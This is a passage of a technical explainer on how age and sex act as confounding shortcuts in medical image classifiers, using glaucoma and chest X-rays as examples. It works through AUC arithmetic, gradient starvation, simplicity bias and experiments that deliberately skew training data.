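# Age and sex as confounders in medical classifiers: how they come to dominate learned features, and what rebalancing does about it

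## Age and sex as confounders: the basic concepts

A medical classifier is a computer program that uses an image or recording of a patient to estimate how likely they are to have a given disease. Developers train it on examples from patients whose diagnosis they know. If the ill patients in those examples are also older than the healthy ones, or more often male, the program can perform well by recognising age or sex while learning little about the disease. Age and sex then act as confounders. The classifier appears accurate on the data its developers collected but makes mistakes on people who don't fit the pattern, such as a young patient who is ill or an old one who is healthy.

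The running example is glaucoma, a group of diseases in which progressive damage to the optic nerve leads to loss of vision. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. In these photographs, the optic nerve appears as a pale disc with a hollow, called the cup, in the middle. *PAPILA* (Kovalyk, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), which describes a public dataset of such photographs, explains that the cup grows as glaucoma advances. A high ratio of the cup's diameter to the disc's is therefore one of the standard signs.

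### Embedding and final layer

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values that training tunes until the outputs fit the known diagnoses. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, describe the usual design as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor reduces the image to a list of numbers, the embedding, and a predictor turns that list into a diagnosis. The predictor can be as simple as a single final layer, which multiplies each number z in the embedding by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total s into a probability p between 0 and 1:

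p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Showing that a model contains information about age does not show that its diagnoses depend on that information. In a simplified embedding, one number might rise with the width of the cup and another with the patient's age, though real embeddings usually spread each property across many numbers. If training leaves the age number with a weight of zero, the embedding still contains the patient's age, but the diagnosis does not depend on it. If the weight is large, two patients with identical optic discs get different scores because one of them is older.

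### Prevalence and AUC

Prevalence is the share of a group who have the disease: the number of cases divided by the number of people in the group.

The usual measure of a classifier's accuracy is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. To turn scores into decisions, a clinic has to pick a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who score above it, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who score below it. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold. *ROC Analysis for Paired Comparison Data* (2022) notes that the area under this curve is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney statistic, a standard measure of whether the values in one group tend to exceed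 those in another.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUC does not guarantee that 70 out of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 70% have the disease. It also includes every pair of one ill and one healthy patient, even an ill 80-year-old and a healthy 30-year-old. A classifier that ranks people by age orders that pair correctly without detecting any sign of glaucoma.

### Confounders and shortcuts

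For a medical classifier, a confounder is a variable associated with both the appearance of the input and the diagnosis. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, identify both links for age, which is associated with how the image looks and how prevalent the disease is. Confounding requires both links. If nothing in a retinal photograph changed with age, a network working from the photograph alone could not exploit an age difference between ill and healthy patients. If ill and healthy patients had the same age distribution, knowing a patient's age would not by itself help with the diagnosis.

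Epidemiologists use the word "confounder" more strictly, because they want to know whether an exposure such as smoking causes an outcome. They traditionally defined a confounder as any variable that precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) call this definition inadequate in *On the definition of a confounder*, because adjusting for some variables that meet it adds bias. Similarly, age's association with both image and diagnosis is a reason to examine a classifier more closely, but it does not settle whether a developer should try to remove age's influence.

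The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. They lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them has the same weakness, which shows only when it is given an image of a cow without grass, such as one on a beach.

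In medical imaging, age or sex is often called a shortcut when it predicts the diagnosis because of how it is distributed in the dataset, and stops doing so when that distribution changes. Sex can be a confounder in a set of chest X-rays even if no network uses it, and it becomes a shortcut when one does. Ordinary testing will not reveal whether a network relies on such a shortcut, because developers normally test on a random part of their data. That part has the same mix of ages as the rest, so a rule based on age works as well there as it did in training. *SHORTKIT-ML* adds the concern that when developers reuse the embedding of a foundation model, a large network trained once and then applied to many diagnoses, a shortcut in the embedding can spread to all of them.

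### Three reasons why age can predict a diagnosis

A link between age and glaucoma in a dataset can come from how researchers recruited patients, from a real difference in risk, or from changes in the eye that disease and ageing share, and these causes call for different responses.

Recruitment often produces a sampling artefact because researchers find ill patients and healthy people in different places, which attract people of different ages. In PAPILA, the glaucoma patients came from a hospital's glaucoma unit and the healthy controls from primary care. Among people under 47, the dataset contains 60 healthy eyes and none with confirmed glaucoma. Among people aged 80 to 90, it contains ten healthy eyes and ten with glaucoma. Leaving aside a few suspected cases, a network could label every eye from people under 47 healthy and never be wrong. Yet glaucoma does occur in younger people. Kovalyk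 and colleagues, who published PAPILA, report that it affects one in 200 people under 50, compared with one in ten over 80.

Those last figures also reflect a real difference in risk. Velez-Nandayapa, Eggenschwiler and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence rates and prevalence of treated glaucoma in the United Kingdom*, counted cases from prescriptions and operations in general-practice records and found a prevalence of 0.3% among people aged 18 to 59 and 9.4% among those over 80, roughly thirty times as high. The true figures are probably higher, because this method misses people with undiagnosed glaucoma. No change in recruitment would remove this gap. A doctor who sees the same doubtful optic disc in a 40-year-old and an 85-year-old has good reason to worry more about the second. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) argues that age is likewise a meaningful risk factor for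 Alzheimer's disease, that the link will still be there in the clinic, and that a model forced to disregard it would do worse.

Ageing and disease share biology when they change the same tissue in the same way. The retinal nerve fibre layer, a sheet of fibres that runs to the optic nerve, thins in glaucoma, and doctors measure its thickness to catch the disease early. It also thins with age in healthy people. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of Optic Nerve Head and Parapapillary Atrophy Changes*, scanned 149 healthy eyes twice, five years apart, and found an average loss of 1.59 micrometres. That agrees with the 0.3 micrometres a year that *Ocular Manifestations in Patients with Werner Syndrome* cites for healthy people, compared with 0.7 for patients with well-controlled glaucoma. At those rates, 21 years of healthy ageing thin the layer as much as nine years of well-controlled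 glaucoma. A network that responds to a thin layer is therefore detecting a sign of both age and glaucoma, and removing everything that correlates with age will also remove some of the signal for the disease.

Comparing ill and healthy patients of the same age can partly show which of these explanations lies behind a given link. *Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026), which calls shared biology "overlap", argues that a benefit that depends on age predicting the diagnosis should vanish in such a comparison, whereas an overlap should persist because it is in the image features themselves. The comparison does not separate a sampling artefact from real risk, because equalising the ages removes both. No other analysis of the dataset alone can separate them either, since Jones and colleagues show that a link worth keeping and a link worth removing can produce identical data. Telling them apart requires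 knowing how the researchers found their patients and how common the disease is where the classifier will be used. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest picturing that setting and asking whether the link would still hold there. In most datasets, it would probably hold only partly.

Sex can predict a diagnosis in the same ways. The ill patients a clinic recruits may happen to be mostly men. Treated glaucoma is somewhat more common in men in the British records, although Velez-Nandayapa and colleagues found no consensus on sex and glaucoma in the wider literature. Tissue can also differ by sex. Breast cancer, for example, looks different in men and women because their breast density differs.

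### An example cohort of 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital assembles the following patients to train a glaucoma classifier, with "older" meaning 60 or over.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Younger | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

The rule "older means ill" gives every older patient a score of 1 and every younger patient a score of 0, without using the photographs. Pairing each ill patient with each healthy one gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. In 400 × 400 = 160,000 of them, the ill patient is older and the healthy one younger, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, it ranks them the wrong way round. In the remaining 80,000 pairs, both patients are in the same age group, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is therefore (160,000 +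 40,000) / 250,000 = 0.80.

The area under the ROC curve is also 0.80. The rule correctly identifies 400 of the 500 ill patients, a sensitivity of 0.80, and 400 of the 500 healthy ones, a specificity of 0.80. A yes-or-no rule has only one point between the two ends of the curve, and the convention in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) is to join the points with straight lines. The area under these lines is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

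A classifier trained on photographs of these patients could thus reach an AUC of 0.80 having learned only that glaucoma patients tend to be old. Training also tends to favour a broad, easily detected cue like age over subtler signs of disease. A classifier that used only age would miss all 100 younger patients who are ill and raise a false alarm for all 100 older patients who are healthy. Within either age group, it would give every patient the same score, so its AUC would be 0.50.

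In this cohort, age is useful even to a classifier that reads the optic disc. Suppose a photograph shows a doubtful sign that is twice as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones, at any age. For an older patient, the sign raises the odds of disease from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. For a younger patient, it raises them from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, or 33%. Both probabilities are correct for this cohort, but whether they are correct elsewhere depends on why 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones had the disease. If those rates reflect only the hospital's recruitment, and the disease is actually equally common at both ages, the classifier will overdiagnose older patients and underdiagnose younger ones.

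### Balanced group sizes and balanced prevalence

Age confounds this cohort even though there are as many older patients as younger ones, and as many ill patients as healthy ones. Those totals do not show that illness is spread unevenly between the age groups.

Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, deliberately used this structure, with sex in place of age and a disease of narrowed arteries in place of glaucoma. One of their training sets has 20 healthy and 4 ill women, and 4 healthy and 20 ill men. The set has 24 people of each sex, and 24 ill and 24 healthy people, but the disease is five times as common in the men as in the women. In the glaucoma cohort, the disease is four times as common in the older patients as in the younger ones.

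"Balanced" can therefore mean two things. Balanced group sizes means equal numbers of patients in each age or sex group, whatever the prevalence within each. Balanced prevalence means the same share of ill patients in every group, so that age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. Either can exist without the other. For example, a cohort of 400 older ill, 400 older healthy, 100 younger ill and 100 younger healthy patients has four times as many older people as younger ones, but half of each group is ill, so the rule "older means ill" has an AUC of 0.50. The small younger group is still a drawback, because the network sees few examples of glaucoma at that age. The shared prevalence need not be 50%, and 10% in both groups would also work. Developers can also balance prevalence by weighting patients differently in training, without recruiting or discarding anyone.

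Balancing both age and sex requires equal prevalence in every combination of the two. Imagine 250 patients in each of four groups, with a prevalence of 80% among older men and younger women and 20% among older women and younger men. Prevalence is then 50% in both age groups and both sexes, so neither age nor sex alone predicts the diagnosis, but a network that combines them can still reach an AUC of 0.80. Coarse age groups hide a similar problem. If the ill patients in the "older" group average 78 years and the healthy ones 66, age still predicts the diagnosis within that group, even if prevalence is the same in every group.

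A dataset with balanced prevalence can still be biased. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, split an image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the patient's group. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known. Unequal prevalence violates that condition, as the doubtful optic disc showed, and so do differences between groups in how the disease looks or how doctors label it. For example, if doctors record a quarter of the glaucoma cases in younger patients as healthy, a developer can equalise the recorded prevalence and still train on labels that are wrong more often for younger patients.

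## Theory: why training favours age and sex over subtler signs

In the example cohort, where 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones are ill, age has two advantages over a subtle sign in the optic disc. Age predicts the diagnosis better, so even an ideal classifier would give it more weight. A network may also learn age sooner, and its errors then shrink, which weakens the training signal for learning the sign.

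### Image evidence and group prevalence

Bayes' rule shows how much weight age deserves. Write x for the sign as it appears in the photograph and g for the patient's age group. The log odds of disease are the natural logarithm of the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy:

log [P(ill | x, g) / P(healthy | x, g)] = log [P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy)] + log [P(ill | g) / P(healthy | g)]

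The first term on the right is the image evidence, which compares how often ill and healthy eyes look like the one in the image. The second is the prior log odds, which depend only on prevalence in the patient's group. Strictly, the first term should compare ill and healthy patients of the same age. Leaving out age assumes that the sign and age are independent given disease, so that glaucoma looks the same in a 40-year-old as in an 80-year-old. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives an equivalent sum for any two sets of features that are independent given the label. It adds the log odds from each set and subtracts the log odds for the whole population, which would otherwise be counted twice. The subtracted term is zero in the example cohort because half of the patients are ill.

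The prior log odds are log 4 = 1.39 for older patients and −1.39 for younger ones, a difference of 2.77. We assume the sign is normally distributed with the same spread in ill and healthy patients, and that the two means are half a standard deviation apart. The image evidence is then 0.5x, where x is the number of standard deviations from the midpoint between the means. It averages 0.125 in ill patients and −0.125 in healthy ones, a difference of 0.25, and the sign alone gives an AUC of 0.64. For age, the difference between the average ill and the average healthy patient is 1.66, more than six times as large. It is smaller than 2.77 because a fifth of patients do not fit the pattern.

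Even a classifier with both terms exactly right would therefore miss nearly all the younger patients with glaucoma. A younger patient's probability exceeds 50% only when the sign lies more than 2.77 standard deviations above the midpoint, which happens in about six of every 1,000 younger patients with the disease. Adding the sign to age raises the AUC within each age group from 0.50 to 0.64, but the whole-cohort AUC only from 0.80 to 0.84. A developer who looks only at the whole-cohort AUC could easily fail to notice that a network had not learned the sign.

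Ordinary training tends towards this sum. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that it calibrates predictions for each group to that group's prevalence in the training data, which amounts to including the prior term. This is correct for patients like those in the cohort. For a developer who wants equal accuracy in every combination of diagnosis and group, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* that the best score is the ordinary score minus the logarithm of each combination's frequency. In the example, this subtraction cancels the age term and leaves the image evidence.

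A network that sees only the photograph must first infer the patient's age group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) splits such a prediction into inferring the group from the input and then applying that group's prevalence. If features of the retina make it 90% likely that a patient is older, those features alone imply a risk of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. The log odds are then 1.05, compared with 1.39 for a patient known to be older, so age has less influence when the network cannot infer it with certainty.

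### How errors drive training

Training adjusts a network in small steps. At each step, the computer works out how the training error would change if each adjustable value changed slightly, and moves every value in the direction that reduces the error. These rates of change make up the gradient. Classifiers usually measure error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis. With y = 1 for an ill patient and y = 0 for a healthy one, the gradient of this error with respect to the score s is simply

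p − y

The gradient for the weight on a number z in the embedding is the average of (p − y) × z over all patients, where p is the predicted probability and y is the true label. A patient whose prediction is nearly right therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, whatever signs of disease the photograph contains.

An untrained classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.5 on every patient. Once it has learned only the prevalence in each age group, its errors differ sharply between patients.

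| | Patients | Predicted probability | Size of error before | Size of error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, ill | 400 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Younger, healthy | 400 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Younger, ill | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Older, healthy | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose the embedding contains one number for age, +1 for older and −1 for younger patients, and another for the subtle sign. At the start of training, the gradient has a size of 0.30 for the age weight and 0.125 for the sign weight, so age gains influence faster. After the classifier has learned age, the gradient for the age weight is zero. The gradient for the sign weight is 0.25 times the average error, so it falls by 36%, from 0.125 to 0.08, as the average error falls from 0.5 to 0.32.

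The 800 patients who fit the pattern now supply only 40% of the gradient they supplied before. The 200 exceptions supply more than before and account for half of the remaining total. The gradient left for learning the sign therefore depends on the share of exceptions, λ. The average error after learning age is 2λ(1 − λ). If 1% of patients were exceptions instead of 20%, this error would be 0.02, and learning age would cut the gradient for the sign by 96%.

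In this two-number model, the sign eventually gets its proper weight, because the error has a single minimum and training with small enough steps reaches it. In real networks, the delay can be permanent. They must first compute the number for the sign in their earlier layers, and developers stop training after a limited time. A large network can also memorise the exceptions by their incidental details, which removes the errors that would have led it to learn the sign. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, note that networks can fit such exceptions almost perfectly during training and still misclassify new ones.

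### Errors measured after one pass through the data

Kurian and colleagues measured these errors in two collections of chest X-rays. They trained a standard image network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in one collection and an enlarged heart in the other. After one epoch, a single pass through the training data, they used the size of p − y to measure each image's difficulty. Average difficulty varied almost linearly with age, with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. Older patients were easier for the network to classify if they were ill and harder if they were healthy.

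This is the pattern in the table, shown across a continuous range of ages. The correlations appear to describe averages over age bins, so individual patients may fall far from the lines. Kurian and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the network relies too heavily on age. However, an ideal classifier would show the same slopes, because its prior log odds also rise with age. Similar slopes could arise even if the network didn't use age at all, for example if older patients had more advanced disease and healthy old chests looked more like diseased ones. The measurement shows that errors correlate with age very early in training, but not that the network makes too little use of other signs.

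### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In its example, every member of a class has one feature and only some have a second. Either feature would identify the class, but the trained network is not confident about an example that has only the second, because during training it could already classify every example with the second feature by using the first.

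Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a mathematical definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data and z₂ the network's response to another at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

They proved that when two features overlap in the same examples, strengthening the dominant one makes the network respond less to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class problems with cross-entropy and very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their parameters.

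They also tested a network on classifying celebrities in photographs as blond or dark-haired, a task in which sex predicts the label. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% on blond men. A penalty on large scores, which keeps errors from vanishing once the network has learned the strongest feature, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. The improvement fits the theory, but Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, so it may have helped partly by shifting scores towards "blond".

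Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation, the failure to learn weaker features, can protect a network from fitting noise if the dominant feature is equally reliable in new data.

### Simplicity bias and availability

A feature's strength in the training data only partly explains whether a network learns it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) defines simplicity bias as a tendency to rely on the simplest available features that reduce training error, and credits the idea to Shah and colleagues (2020). Researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. The definitions collected in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) include the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes and the complexity of the smallest network that can learn the feature.

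Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, replaced simplicity with two quantities they could vary separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They argue that the "strength" used by Pezeshki and colleagues mixes the two. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, and the researchers varied the size of the shapes. An image network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. They judged this by comparing each network with a statistically optimal classifier, which also makes some use of the less predictive feature.

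In an approximate analysis, networks with one hidden layer and the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, are biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features. Purely linear networks have no such bias. In experiments with artificial data, the bias grew with the number of layers.

The theory favours age if signs of ageing are spread over much of the retina and the sign of glaucoma occupies a small part of the disc's rim. Age would then be both more predictive and more available, and a network would give it more weight than the log odds justify. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) offers a condition for which feature comes first. A network learns the shortcut faster early in training if

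β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the real sign, and α can be read as the share of examples that fit the pattern. If 80% of examples fit, age would come first if its features were more than 1.67 times as strong as those of the disease. This condition applies to a simplified network, and nobody appears to have measured these strengths for age and glaucoma.

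### What happens later in training

A network that learns age first may still learn the subtler sign later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed this in a network with one hidden layer. In their model, the real sign is whether two binary inputs agree or differ, so neither input is informative alone. The shortcut is a third input that matches the label in all but a share λ of examples. They proved that the network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially from early in training. When λ is extremely small, this suppresses learning of the real sign. The network then classifies almost all examples that fit the shortcut correctly and almost all the exceptions incorrectly, even with as much data as it would normally need to learn the real sign.

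With a constant share of exceptions, the outcome can be different. In an idealised version with a single neuron, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at

log [(1 − λ) / λ]

For 20% exceptions this is log 4 = 1.39, the same as the prior log odds of the older group. The real sign grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log [(1 − λ) / λ], which contains the average error derived above. The rate is 0.44 with 20% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, about a fifth as fast. In simulations of the full network with enough exceptions, several neurons learned the real sign after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this part for the full network.

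Chou and Hoang found cases in which a strong shortcut even helped networks learn the true rule. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even, which matched the answer in a chosen share of the training examples. They then tested the networks only on examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. When the shortcut was right half the time in training, and therefore useless, none of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads passed. When it was right 90% of the time, 23 did. For one-layer networks with one head, the same change reduced the number that passed from ten to none.

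Chou and Hoang's explanation, like gradient starvation, starts from the network's prediction errors. Once the network has learned the shortcut, examples that fit it produce almost no gradient. In the 90% condition, the gradient from the exceptions was about nine times as large in one-layer networks and 17 times as large in two-layer ones. They suggest that this lets a sufficiently capable network reorganise around the true rule, though they have not tested the cause directly.

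The result suggests that shortcuts do not always block learning, but it is weak evidence about medical images. The true rule removes every error in the number task, but in the example cohort, learning the subtle sign perfectly would reduce the average error on younger ill patients only from 0.80 to about 0.77. Most of the gradient from the exceptions would remain, and memorising those patients would reduce it much further.

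The training algorithm matters too. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of taking small steps on random batches of data. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared it with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. On artificial data with a simple shortcut and a complex real feature, networks trained with Adam learned more of the real feature than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. Results for stochastic gradient descent may therefore overstate the problem for networks trained with Adam. However, Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to Adam did not prevent starvation in a small two-dimensional example.

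### Why age can keep its influence after training

Slow learning is not the only reason for a shortcut's influence. Lim and colleagues studied linear networks trained with squared error on data that fall into clusters, some much larger than others. Features of the larger clusters are learned faster, and they also keep more weight once training has finished. If a cluster contains a share π of the data, its centre lies at distance m from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters, then in the simplest case the final weight has the size

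πm / (v + πm²)

With m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 80% of the data gets a weight of 0.44 and one with 20% gets 0.17. If there were no variation within clusters, both would get a weight of 1. Lim and colleagues show that the imbalance can remain even when a training method controls the margin between classes. Some earlier work had attributed the lasting influence of shortcuts mainly to a preference for the widest margin.

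This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are unbiased by Hermann and colleagues, who tested whether a network uses the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. Lim and colleagues measured the shortcut's total influence, including any that is optimal for the training data. A group that makes up most of the data can therefore dominate the result without any flaw in the training.

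Bombari and Mondelli find that regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small to prevent overfitting, can also make linear regression rely on a spurious feature. In their model, the label depends only on the real feature, and regression learns no spurious correlation on average unless the penalty is added. The penalty that gives the lowest error on new data of the same kind lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises as the penalty increases. A developer who tunes a model on patients resembling the training set may therefore increase its dependence on age without intending to.

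### Never learned, or learned and outweighed

When a disease sign is "crowded out", either the network never learned it and the embedding lacks it, or the embedding contains it but age outweighs it in the final score. Changing only the final layer can help in the second case, but it cannot restore information missing from the embedding.

A classifier that has learned only age and one that has learned both age and the sign, with ideal weights, would do almost equally badly on exceptions. When ranking younger ill patients against older healthy ones, the first has an AUC of 0 and the second about 0.0002, because the sign almost never overcomes a gap of 2.77. Their AUCs differ more within a single age group, at 0.50 and 0.64, because the age term is the same for everyone. An AUC of 0.50 within age groups can mean either that the sign is absent from the embedding or that it is present with a weight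 near zero. Only a test of the embedding itself can distinguish these two explanations.

For the same reason, longer training may not help even if the network has learned the sign. Tan and colleagues trained text classifiers on data in which one group had about four times the prevalence of the other, as in the example cohort, then tested them on data with the pattern reversed. Throughout training, accuracy in the worst-performing group was lower on the reversed data than on unreversed data, including for a set of clinical notes in which sex was the confounder. No choice of stopping point would therefore have closed the gap, but the gap could also result from a network learning the real signs and giving more weight to the confounder.

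Kina and Petersen provide more direct evidence that the network learns the subtler sign but the shortcut outweighs it. They studied collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, with chest drains as the shortcut. Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without drains raised the AUC on exceptions from 0.23 to 0.73, without changing the embedding. Together with LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, this suggests that when exceptions are fairly common, the sign is more likely to be outweighed than never learned. When exceptions are very rare, the proofs suggest that the network never learns the sign.

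### Assumptions behind the theory

None of these proofs concerns a network trained on medical images with age or sex as the confounder. In many of them, the real feature is also more informative than a subtle sign of disease would be. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a standard set-up in which the real features predict the training labels perfectly and the shortcut predicts them imperfectly. A network could then ignore the shortcut and still classify every training example correctly. In the example cohort, however, ignoring age would reduce the AUC from 0.84 to 0.64, so some reliance on age is not a failure of training.

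The log-odds sum assumes that age and the sign are independent given disease, and this assumption can fail. The retinal nerve fibre layer thins with both age and glaucoma, so a thin layer is weaker evidence of disease in an 85-year-old than in a 40-year-old. The image evidence then depends on age, and subtracting any fixed age term won't leave a pure measure of disease.

The accounts of how features develop from scratch also assume that training starts from random values. Many medical classifiers instead reuse a foundation model whose embedding already contains many features. If developers freeze that embedding and train only a single final layer, training cannot change whether the embedding contains the subtler sign, only how much weight the final layer gives it.

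## Experiments that skew the training data on purpose

Researchers check whether networks trained on medical images behave as the theory predicts by controlling how closely sex or age tracks the diagnosis in the training data. In the cleanest design, they fix the numbers of men, women, ill patients and healthy patients, and vary only the share of ill patients who are men, from half in a balanced set to all in the most skewed one. They then test each network on data in which the disease is equally common in men and women, so knowing a patient's sex doesn't help predict the diagnosis.

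Since the researchers impose the skew themselves, they can conclude that it caused the differences they find between networks. Increasing the skew in steps also shows how the damage grows with it. Datasets collected in the usual way rarely allow either conclusion, because the men and women in them may also differ in the hospital they attended or the stage of their disease.

A fall in AUC on balanced data shows that a network depends on sex or age, but not that its training went wrong. In the example cohort, even the ideal classifier's AUC would fall from 0.84 to 0.57 on balanced data. This is below the 0.64 it could reach from the subtle sign alone, because age still strongly affects its scores but is no longer related to the diagnosis.

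### Early experiments on chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues varied the share of women in sets of chest X-rays from 0% to 100%. They gave men and women the same number of images of each disease before mixing them, so sex did not predict the diagnosis. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the images, the average AUC for that sex over 14 diseases was significantly lower than with an even split, because of unbalanced group sizes rather than confounding. Networks trained on an even split did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone.

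In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise heart failure using X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. In one training set, every patient with heart failure was of one sex and every patient without it was of the other. On test patients in whom sex and heart failure were unrelated, the network reached an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on a similar number of patients without the skew. In two larger public collections, with pneumonia as the diagnosis, the same skew lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63.

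They also skewed the data by age, dividing patients at 63. That network reached an AUC of 0.66 for heart failure (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). It had apparently learned some signs of the disease, even though age alone would have classified every training patient correctly. The interval is wide because the test set had only 111 patients.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that skewing the training data by sex does so much damage because networks can identify sex so easily. In the hospital's X-rays, a network could identify sex with an AUC of 0.96, but age with only 0.72. This fits the theory that networks rely more on whichever feature is easier to extract. Pacemakers fit the theory less well, since a network could detect them with an AUC of 0.97, yet skewing the data by pacemaker did no measurable harm. But only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, so the estimate of harm is imprecise.

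When every ill patient in the training set is a man, the network has no examples of the disease in women to learn from. Its errors on women may come partly from this lack of examples, as in the experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, and not only from using sex as a shortcut. A milder skew reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Arterial disease in 147 people

Knopp and colleagues tested mild skews as well as the extreme one. They imaged the calf muscles of 147 people, some with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries. They used photoacoustic tomography, which sends light into the body and forms an image from the sound the tissue gives off in response. They kept 40 people for testing and drew each training set of 48 from a separate pool of 86. They tested four prevalence ratios, each the prevalence in men divided by the prevalence in women.

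| Prevalence ratio | Healthy women | Ill women | Healthy men | Ill men | AUC from sex alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Infinite | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 1.00 |

For each ratio, they trained ten networks on different random draws and evaluated them as a group. The balanced networks did about equally well on test sets with any of the four ratios. The networks trained with an infinite ratio had an AUC 0.21 lower on balanced test data than on data skewed like their training set.

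The skew also shifted errors towards missing the disease in women. For each sex, Knopp and colleagues divided the number of missed cases by the number of false alarms, then subtracted the men's figure from the women's. This gap generally widened as the prevalence ratio rose. Between a ratio of five and an infinite one, the median gap grew while the mean shrank slightly, which they attributed to the small test pool.

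With so few people, these figures are all imprecise. Even the balanced networks' AUC of 0.79 for the disease had a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.94, a range wider than the 0.21 fall. The researchers also did not control for age, so sets with more ill men may have had a different mix of ages.

### Principal components of the embedding

To see what had changed inside the networks, Knopp and colleagues compared their embeddings. An embedding of 1,000 numbers places each patient at a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, which nobody can plot. Principal component analysis reduces it to a few dimensions by finding the directions in which the points are most spread out. If zᵢ is the embedding of patient i, z̄ is the average embedding and v is a direction of length 1, the first principal component is the v that maximises

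(1/n) Σ [v · (zᵢ − z̄)]²

The second principal component is the direction of greatest spread among those at right angles to the first. The calculation uses neither sex nor diagnosis. If men and women still form separate clusters along these two directions, differences linked to sex must account for much of the variation in the embedding.

The researchers measured the separation between groups by the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance that the points in one group would have to move to take the places of the points in the other. For two groups of n points, a and b, it is

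W = min over σ of (1/n) Σ ‖aᵢ − b_σ(i)‖

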